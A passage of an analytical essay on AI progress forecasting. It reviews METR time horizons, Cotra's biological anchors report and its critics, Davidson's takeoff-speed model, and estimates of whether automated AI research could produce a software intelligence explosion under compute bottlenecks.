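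Lewis admits that changing the curve for all benchmarks at once would not change the broad picture. A bigger problem is that the method assumes the same curve shape for every benchmark, even though people design new benchmarks to separate the newest models. If recent tests separate models more sharply, or favour skills that recent models happen to have, steady progress could look like acceleration. Lewis suspects that this explains some of the apparent speed-up in 2024, but concedes that the data also fit a real speed-up.

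Minutes are equal units, but they may not be the right units for measuring capability. METR put the time horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability is proportional to minutes, Opus 4.6 added more capability than all previous AI progress combined. Measured in doublings, the increase was 1.3, compared with about 8 from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds doublings more plausible, because the time people need seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. That time also depends on who does the task. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code.

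Others are less pessimistic about particular measures. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) had made a similar case against benchmark scores in February, but treated time horizons as a more natural unit, along with the profits that AI agents earn and the time people save by using AI. One commenter on Lewis's essay replied that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with it. The commenter liked Lewis's suggestion that money is the least bad measure, and noted that if the revenue trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years. Another commenter argued that the two graphs show the same thing in different units, since steady gains on an index of this kind are exponential gains in the odds of success. Lewis had said much the same about the graphs, and it is still unclear which units match what people care about.

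Changing the scale causes limited problems for forecasting, because it mostly preserves the order of the models and the dates. A model that is six months ahead of a straight-line trend on an index is still six months ahead when the trend is redrawn as an exponential curve in minutes. This is a good reason to measure surprises in years, as AI Impacts did. Claims about acceleration depend more on the scale, so a forecaster who makes one should name the scale and check the claim on another.

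### Smooth inputs, sudden effects

Surprises would be possible even with a perfect scale, because consequences often depend on crossing a threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it is launched at about 7,000 knots or more. Rockets could therefore improve gradually for years without affecting the speed record for delivering a weapon across the ocean, and the first one fast enough to cross had to break that record by a huge margin. Grace notes that someone who had followed rocket speeds before 1957 could have predicted this jump.

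The same can happen with AI that works unsupervised. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right will finish a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right will do so 90% of the time. A plot of accuracy per step would show a gain of less than one percentage point, but a company that needs nine successes in ten would have no use for the first model and might give the second the whole job.

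A forecaster can prepare for a jump of this kind by finding the threshold and tracking whatever is approaching it. Nobody knows where the threshold is for the most important effects of AI. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, a companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, grants that steady trend lines often continue for another year or two. Knowing which level on the trend line matters is harder. Rocket engineers could calculate the speed needed to cross an ocean, but AI researchers have no comparable formula for the level of ability at which AI could continue their research without them.

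## The 2020 biological anchors report

The best-known attempt to calculate such a level for AI started from biology. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) and when somebody could afford that much. Convergence Analysis loosely defines TAI as AI that could change society at least as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The report's median date for TAI was around 2050. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credited the report with getting most of the hard parts right but missing the date by about twenty years.

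Nobody can score the forecast date yet, because TAI has not arrived. But Cotra published each of the forecast's inputs, so readers can already check several of them against six years of data.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra counted computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Her central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much to run at human speed, since artificial designs were probably less efficient than the brain. Training it would take far more:

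training computation = F × H × N

F is the computation the model does per second of human-speed experience. N is the number of data points needed to train it, which grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many seconds of experience each data point takes. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one trained to learn new professions might need months of experience for each data point.

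Cotra's short horizons ran from one second to about a thousand, and the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 32 seconds. A comment on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the report's median for N as 22 trillion. So:

10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

That is close to 10³¹, Cotra's own median for short horizons. A nine-hour horizon multiplies the answer by a thousand, and a one-year horizon multiplies it by a million. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

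Two of the anchors, lifetime and evolution, don't use this formula. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because AI models needed much more practice than people. GPT-3 had read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had practised for 10,000 lifetimes. For evolution, she multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all the animals alive at any one time. She got the 10²⁵ by treating our average ancestor as something like a nematode worm, with 10²¹ alive at once and each using 10⁴ FLOP per second.

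| Anchor | Assumption | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The model learns from roughly a human lifetime's computation, with a thousandfold allowance | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback comes within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | Less than medium horizon | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | About 10³⁴, by the sum above | 30% |
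| Long horizon | Feedback takes months or years | Up to about 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all animal brains | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Even evolution's total is too little | More than 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra acknowledged that the weights are judgements. She also made one correction based on economics. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, so if that much computation were enough for TAI, some company would surely have built it already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

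### When the money is enough

The second half of the calculation projects what a developer could buy. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, collects Cotra's assumptions:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years.
- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040. Spending then levels off at 1% of the largest economy's output, a ceiling Cotra took from the Manhattan and Apollo projects.
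- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

For each year, the model adds up the probabilities of all the computation requirements that a developer could meet by then. It gives 8% by 2030, about 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the median as 2052. These are probabilities that a developer could afford enough computation, not that anyone has used it successfully. If the requirement exceeds the total computation done by evolution, the model assumes no TAI this century.

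A simplified version of the calculation uses a single compute requirement, 10³⁴ FLOP. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. The price halves twice by 2025, so a dollar then buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and a $1 billion training run uses 4 × 10²⁶. If algorithms also double in efficiency every 2.5 years, they are four times as efficient by 2025, and the run's effective compute, measured at 2020 efficiency, is 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

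The requirement is still about six million times larger. Hadshar gives Cotra's doubling time for spending as 2.5 years too, so all three factors double in that time and effective compute grows eightfold. Closing the gap takes about seven and a half such periods, or 19 years, which gives 2044. The run would then cost about $180 billion.

Changing only the algorithmic rate, from 2020 onwards, gives these dates:

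| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | Yearly gain in efficiency | Year 10³⁴ FLOP becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 1.2× | 2046 |
| 2.5 years | 1.3× | 2044 |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 2038 |
| 12 months | 2× | 2036 |
| 7.6 months | 3× | 2032 |

Raising the growth rate from 1.3 to 3 brings the date forward by twelve years. An anchor that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves it by about eight years at the slower rate and four at the faster one. A modest-looking growth rate that compounds for decades can therefore matter more than the strange anchors, on which critics focused much of their attention.

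### Which inputs were right

| Input | Cotra in 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computation per dollar | 1.3× a year | 1.3× a year |
| FLOP per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁷ | Nearly 10¹⁸ |
| Most expensive training run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.2× to 1.4× a year | 3× a year |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes the two growth rates in the last column from published research. Cotra's rate for prices was almost exactly right, but her starting point was nearly ten times too low. She explained in 2022 that she had used an outdated chip, ignored the discounts that big companies get, and assumed that developers used only a third of a chip's capacity when they had reached about half. Correcting the starting point makes the 2044 date almost three years earlier.

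Cotra's forecast of a billion-dollar training run in 2025 looks somewhat high next to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, one of the larger models of that year. It was still much closer than the forecast from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Hadshar reports that in 2022 they predicted the largest experiment by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, a figure that was exceeded by 2023. Astral Codex Ten also finds Cotra close on the growth of spending, though she did not account for companies training their models for longer.

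The report's main error was its estimate of algorithmic progress, on which Cotra wrote that she had spent less time than on any other main component. Her chief source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of image classifiers, programs that recognise what is in a picture. They found that a 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than the 2012 model AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, which meant that the computation required had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for TAI because she suspected that researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than they would on something so vague. She warned that some readers would prefer to adjust the rate the other way.

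In the worked example, that adjustment accounts for five or six of the twelve years. The rest comes from the difference between AlexNet and frontier models. Matching a 2012 image classifier is now easy, which leaves less room for improvement. Gundlach and colleagues report an estimate of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over ten years, or 2.7-fold a year, but calculate that the gain for very small training runs, of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, could be only 20-fold. That is about 1.35-fold a year, almost the rate Cotra chose. Her figure may have been about right for small models, but she was not forecasting those.

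This is mostly ordinary error, but the replacement figure is not fixed either. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the measured gains at 2023 scale, on a logarithmic measure, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has too few starting models of different sizes to test whether the rate depends on scale. Extending threefold growth to 2032 assumes either another advance of that kind or a steady supply of smaller ones.

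According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured growth was 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. The worked example uses a slower rate of 2.3-fold a year because Cotra expected spending to rise less steeply after 2025.

### The revision of 2022

In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The main reason was that she had changed her mind about what AI would need to do, not that she had better measurements of algorithms.

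In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. This lower bar made short horizons more plausible, since programming offers plenty of examples and quick feedback, and a model that only had to speed up AI research might not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. Cotra also gave more weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to about the size of a brain would be enough, and noted that deep learning had gone two more years without stalling.

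One finding suggested a later date. The report had assumed that the data a model needs grows with its parameters raised to the power 0.8, but the 2022 Chinchilla study of language models found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters to make the best use of computation. A commenter on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* put the best ratio at around 30 data points per parameter. At that ratio, Cotra's typical model, with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, would need 9 × 10¹⁵ data points instead of 2.2 × 10¹³, about 400 times as many. In the worked example, this delays the forecast date by seven years.

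Whether the result delays TAI is disputed, because it does so only if the model has to be brain-sized. Another commenter drew nearly the opposite lesson, that a network much smaller than the brain might match it if developers gave it enough data. Brains can't easily get more data, because that would take a longer life or faster neurons, so evolution may have made them larger than they would otherwise need to be.

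### Does the brain tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that Yudkowsky expected TAI sooner than Cotra did and thought her method could not predict the date. The brain's computation is the amount that one design uses. TAI built with a method nobody has discovered yet could have completely different requirements, and its date would depend on when somebody discovers that method.

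Yudkowsky also doubted that new methods reduce the computation needed at a steady rate. He suggested trying to play Go at a professional level using only the techniques of 2006, but with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion in 2016. At roughly Cotra's rates, ten years of progress in methods would reduce the computation needed by about that factor. But researchers in 2006 were only starting to work out how to train deep networks, and they could not have learned how just by using a bigger computer.

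Defenders of the report replied that it estimated when computation would stop being the obstacle to TAI, even for quite wasteful methods, and never claimed to describe how people would build it. On this reading, the report gives a rough outer limit. Using the anchors this way is reasonable, but it makes the median less informative as a prediction, since a better method could arrive at any point before the limit.

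Since 2020, developers have made most of their progress by scaling up the kind of network Cotra had in mind, and according to Astral Codex Ten, no new paradigm of the sort Yudkowsky expected has appeared. But the discount is less steady than Cotra's model assumes, since Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from the switch to transformers alone at 352-fold at 2023 scale. Yudkowsky also argued that TAI would come before the 2050s because, if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would find better ones first. So far he looks right that Cotra's forecast was too late, though the reason was faster progress within the existing approach.

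### One assumption or several

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that the elaborate model added little to its assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, it will eventually be cheap enough for any anchor, including a rerun of evolution.

This objection is strong for the anchors that require the most compute. Once spending reaches its ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy, about 3% a year, and nearly all further progress has to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The objection is weaker for the middle of the distribution. In the worked example, prices, spending and algorithms contribute equally, and 2044 comes before the ceiling matters. Astral Codex Ten adds that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law ends.

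Nostalgebraist's broader point, that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses, has held up better. Hadshar put the superforecasters' growth rates into Cotra's model, kept the anchors unchanged, and got a median of about 2090 instead of 2050. The largest cause of the difference was spending, which the superforecasters expected to double every 8.4 years. Nostalgebraist had also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers.

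The anchors mattered less than either critic suggested. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. This may have been luck, and it doesn't confirm that 10³⁴ FLOP is the right order of magnitude, which nobody will know until TAI exists.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified a more technical fault in 2022. Cotra gave the requirement a very wide distribution but entered the price trend and the algorithmic trend as single values. The model therefore treated its least researched input as certain, and its final distribution was too narrow. It gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential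 models of this kind by challenging their main assumptions and comparing their predictions with results, as climate scientists do.

### What the smooth curves left out

The report measured progress by the computation used in training. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, also improve by using more computation to work through a problem at length before answering. Cotra's three trends don't include this. Astral Codex Ten regards it as a real change in the trend, but probably too small to explain much of the error, given that the model spans some twelve orders of magnitude. That may be true of the median, but a change that brings a capability forward by a year or two still matters a good deal to someone planning for 2028.

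The report did consider reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving rewards. Cotra suggested that developers could train coding models on signals such as whether a program runs and passes its tests. But she doubted that such quick feedback would teach models to carry out long projects, and she gave short horizons a weight of only 20%.

Cotra's horizon, H, is the length of experience behind each lesson in training, not the length of the tasks the trained model can do. Astral Codex Ten confuses the two when it argues that events have ruled out the shortest horizons because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is not yet transformative. Models that learned largely by predicting the next word can now finish software tasks that take people hours, which if anything counts in favour of the short-horizon anchor.

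The most important omission was AI's own contribution to research. Cotra's trends continue at set rates however capable AI becomes. She listed this among the weaknesses in 2022, and Tom Davidson's 2023 model added this feedback from AI to research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The report also left out external events that could stop progress. One commenter pointed out that if regulation delayed AI by twenty years, every forecast that assumed no regulation would look bad in hindsight.

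Cotra now works at METR, and her recent forecasts concern automated AI research more than the price of computation. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that it would outperform top human experts. By March, she had concluded in the blog's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January forecast for software tasks was much too low. She still thought full automation of AI research was more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026, but she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out 2026.

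In August she scored ten of her January predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics but still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. She did not raise her probabilities for the extreme outcomes to match, partly because tasks that are easy to specify for a test also tend to be easier for AI.

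## The compute-centric model of takeoff speed

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) extended Cotra's framework to include AI's contribution to its own development. In Davidson's model, AI can do a larger share of people's cognitive work as effective compute rises. It then speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and enlarges the economy that pays for training runs. Better chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets raise effective compute further.

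The model measures takeoff as the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could automate all of them. It weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the task and could make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. The first 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion and half of it pays for labour.

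This measure stops when AI matches people, so it leaves out the later transition to superintelligence, which Davidson expected to take less than a year. It also measures what AI could do, not its actual effects. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* says regulation could delay those effects for decades.

### Distance divided by speed

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and AI able to do 20% of them would take 10³². The gap is a factor of 10,000, or four factors of ten. He based its size on weak evidence, such as the difference in ability between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and between animals with different brain sizes, and thought anything from one to eight factors of ten was plausible. He expected effective compute to grow by about half a factor of ten each year, or roughly threefold, without any help from AI. In the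 simplest version of the calculation, crossing the gap would therefore take 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years.

A fuller simulation of human investment lengthens this to about 12 years, and adding AI's contribution shortens it to about five. At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, looks up the share of tasks that AI can do, and calculates how much this speeds up research and economic growth. Investors "wake up" once AI could automate 6% of tasks. Research budgets then grow faster, and the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit.

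Suppose AI takes over a share x of research tasks. People can then concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of its tasks than people did, but the tasks left to people limit how much this helps. With Davidson's best guess for how strong that limit is, even unlimited AI labour could multiply output by at most 1/(1 − x)³.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
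|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 2× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× |
| 90% | 10× | 1,000× |

Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, when few tasks remain for people, so AI's help can more than halve the length of takeoff even though it adds little speed at the start.

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. He then adjusted the results by judgement to allow for what the model left out.

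| Percentile | Simulated takeoff (years) | Davidson's own forecast (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The simulated figures cover only runs in which AI could automate everything by 2100. The fastest takeoffs mostly occur when the gap is small and developers can cross much of it just by using more of the world's existing chips for one training run.

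The computation needed for full automation and the size of the gap affect takeoff speed most, and both are among the hardest inputs to measure. When Davidson lowered the median requirement to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff time fell to 1.7 years and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033. He had also kept Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, as Astral Codex Ten reports, human effort alone would cross the 10,000-fold gap in about four years, instead of the eight in the simple calculation.

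A wider gap makes takeoff slower but can bring full automation sooner. If the requirement for full automation stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, a wider gap means useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. The argument that takeoff will be slow because AI will be useful long before it can do everything is therefore also a reason to expect full automation sooner.

### A smooth link between compute and ability

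Davidson's model can produce a takeoff of less than a year without any sudden jump in technology, because continuous progress can still be very fast. He presents this as a reply to Christiano, who had argued that progress would probably be continuous.

The model assumes a smooth link between effective compute and the share of tasks AI can do, so it doesn't show that progress will be continuous. In the best-guess version, the share rises from 20% to 100% without jumps or stalls as effective compute grows from 10³² to 10³⁶ FLOP.

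Suppose instead that AI can do only 15% of tasks until 10³⁶ FLOP because it can't learn on the job, and then acquires that skill and can do everything. The same model would give an almost instant takeoff, even though effective compute had grown smoothly. Full automation would also come later than if automation had increased gradually, since AI would have contributed much less to research beforehand.

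A plateau would lengthen takeoff. If AI stalled at 60% of tasks while effective compute grew another thousandfold, the simple calculation would give a takeoff of 14 years instead of eight. AI's help with research could shorten that time, but by the formula above it could multiply research output by at most 16 while the plateau lasted. A forecaster who had only seen the share of tasks rise from 5% to 15% could not tell which of these links between compute and automation was right.

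Davidson estimated about a 6% chance of a substantial jump around human-level ability, worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Mostly for this reason, he added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year. He also lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30% in general, because the model ignores delays in putting AI to use, moving researchers to new tasks and gathering training data, which it does not treat as a separate input.

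He also lists as a limitation that the model doesn't explain why anyone invests. It assumes that spending grows at one rate before investors recognize AI's potential and at another afterwards. Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, also links effective compute to the share of tasks automated, and automation to economic growth, but it calculates investment from the expected returns. In GATE, a planner who wants to maximize people's consumption over time divides output between consumption and investment in ordinary capital, chips and research. If AI is about to become very productive, the planner starts investing beforehand, but the extra cost of expanding quickly slows the process.

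GATE needs no wake-up threshold, but its planner knows the future the model predicts. Real investors disagree about what AI will do, and may spend too little for years or too much in a bubble. GATE is therefore a useful alternative to Davidson's account of investment, but agreement between the two would be little evidence about jumps, because both assume that automation rises smoothly with effective compute.

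### When software can improve itself

AI could also speed up its own development without any new chips. Consider a company whose AI does all its AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. Let S be the number of equally able AI researchers that the hardware can run, so that S doubles when software becomes twice as efficient. Let I be all the research done so far. If each doubling of I doubles S r times, then:

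S ∝ I^r

Because the AI systems are now the researchers, research accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

dI/dt ∝ I^r

Growth is exponential if r is 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is above 1, growth is superexponential and reaches infinity in finite time. An r of 2 gives the same equation as the hyperbola behind the 1960 population forecast.

The condition is easier to follow one doubling at a time. Each new doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, because the easiest improvements are gone. Twice as many researchers are now available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. That multiplier is 1.35 if r is 0.7 and 0.82 if r is 1.4. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next ones take:

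| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 40 days | 25 days |
| Third | 54 days | 20 days |
| Fourth | 73 days | 17 days |
| Fifth | 98 days | 14 days |

Software becomes 32 times as efficient after five doublings, which take almost ten months if r is 0.7 and three and a half months if r is 1.4. Software can therefore improve a great deal in the first year even if progress is slowing down, as it is when r is 0.7. When r is 1.4, the equation reaches its singularity after about 167 days.

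The table leaves out the waste when many researchers work at once. To include it, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, multiply the length of each successive doubling by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is the number of times research speed doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Their median estimate for p is 0.3, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work and partly because they share a fixed supply of computing power. With r still at 1.4, each doubling then takes 94% as long as the last instead of 82%. Progress still accelerates, because p can't move the multiplier across 1, but it does so much more gradually.

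### Measuring r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth, collects Epoch AI's estimates for five kinds of software:

| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
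| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates of r are above 1, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The estimate for computer vision uses the best data, yet it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. It measures research effort by the number of researchers in the field, whose average ability may have changed. It also tracks the compute needed to train a model, while the argument above depends on the compute needed to run one. An early analysis by Epoch AI suggests that r for language models is at least as high.

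A more serious problem is that computing power grew quickly in the same years. Researchers could run more experiments each year, and each new scale of hardware offered easy improvements that nobody had looked for before. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from better hardware, which would make the estimate of r too high for a world in which hardware stands still. To allow for this, Forethought lowers its best guess to a range of about 0.5 to 2.

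Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision figure and adjust it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers can improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| The supply of computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger scale of hardware offers new easy improvements | 1.7 |
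| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, for example, depends on a judgement about how many extra copies of a model would be as useful as a more capable model. If the multiplier were 1.5 instead of 2, the same chain of adjustments would end at about 0.8, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

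They use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and spread probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% above 1. Their statement that progress will probably accelerate after full automation therefore follows directly from the endpoints they chose.

### How far an explosion could go

The acceleration would last only as long as r stays above 1. Davidson and Houlden simulate a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that this would initially make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They then reduce r by a constant amount each time software efficiency doubles, until r reaches zero at a ceiling on efficiency. With median values, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows down from then on.

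| AI progress at the recent rate | Chance it happens within one year | Chance it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years' worth of progress here means hardware and software progress combined. Davidson and Houlden credit half of recent progress to software, so software alone would have to advance by six years' worth to match it. This makes the results more dramatic than they look. However, the simulation starts with human-level researchers arriving all at once, when earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. A version with gradual automation still gives similar results.

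The ceiling is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden put it 6 to 16 factors of ten above the software that first automates AI research. Part of that estimate comes from a comparison with human learning, which they think uses 100 to a million times less computation than training such an AI would. The rest comes from guesses about how much a learning system could improve on the brain. They think progress is unlikely to become 30 times faster over a full year without a completely new approach to AI, whereas growth in the basic equation becomes infinite.

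### Can more thinking replace more computing power?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company suddenly has a hundred times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the new researchers may end up waiting for experiments to finish. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula from economics:

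F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is computing power for research, L is research labour from people and AI, and γ sets the weight of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weight, and labour then grows a hundredfold while computing power stays the same.

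| σ | Effective research effort | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 30.25 | None |

If σ is below 1, extra labour soon becomes almost useless. Software could then explode on fixed hardware only if improvements got proportionally easier to find as software advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on whether labour grows fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

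One estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A strong shift towards computing power would mean that it can easily substitute for researchers, and so that σ is high. The estimate was σ = 2.58, which is high enough to allow an intelligence explosion.

But a fixed amount of computing power allows fewer useful experiments as the leading models get bigger. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the leading models instead of computing power, their estimate fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

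Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data on research computing are especially poor. Whitfill and Wu had a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They admit that this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments, which the second estimate depends on, never changed. The result is a good reason to take the bottleneck seriously, but it can't establish how strong the bottleneck is.

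Other evidence is mostly about how researchers could work around a shortage of computing power. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts and stop unpromising runs early. In interviews for *AI 2027* that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers thought they would make progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That is a fairly small change, though, and their answers may not hold for a much larger one.

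Davidson and Houlden set σ at exactly 1. On their median assumptions, 900 times as much research labour, from 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast, makes software progress about 15 times faster. This estimate already allows for a severe shortage of computing power, but with σ at 1 the shortage can never stop progress. A σ slightly below 1 would make little difference at first but a decisive one as AI labour kept growing.

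Training time would also slow a cycle in which each generation of models builds the next, because the largest models take months to train. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of making models more capable. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulation, the results barely changed.

### Ability and efficiency as separate conditions

The argument from r treats a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to some number of weaker ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to improve at the same time in capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, the amount of work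 it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks.

If only efficiency improves, AI does more work on the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. The model therefore gives each kind of improvement a separate r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
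|---|---|---|
| Returns to capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Returns to efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of them, and uncertainty about how fast it is improving matters more than all the other inputs combined. The share of simulations that explode rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

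The 49% doesn't account for every obstacle. Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what they need for experiments or training, so Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck could still stop an explosion in the simulations where one occurs. The capability estimate also assumes that research tasks become rarer at a steady rate as the time people need for them increases.

### Evidence from before automation

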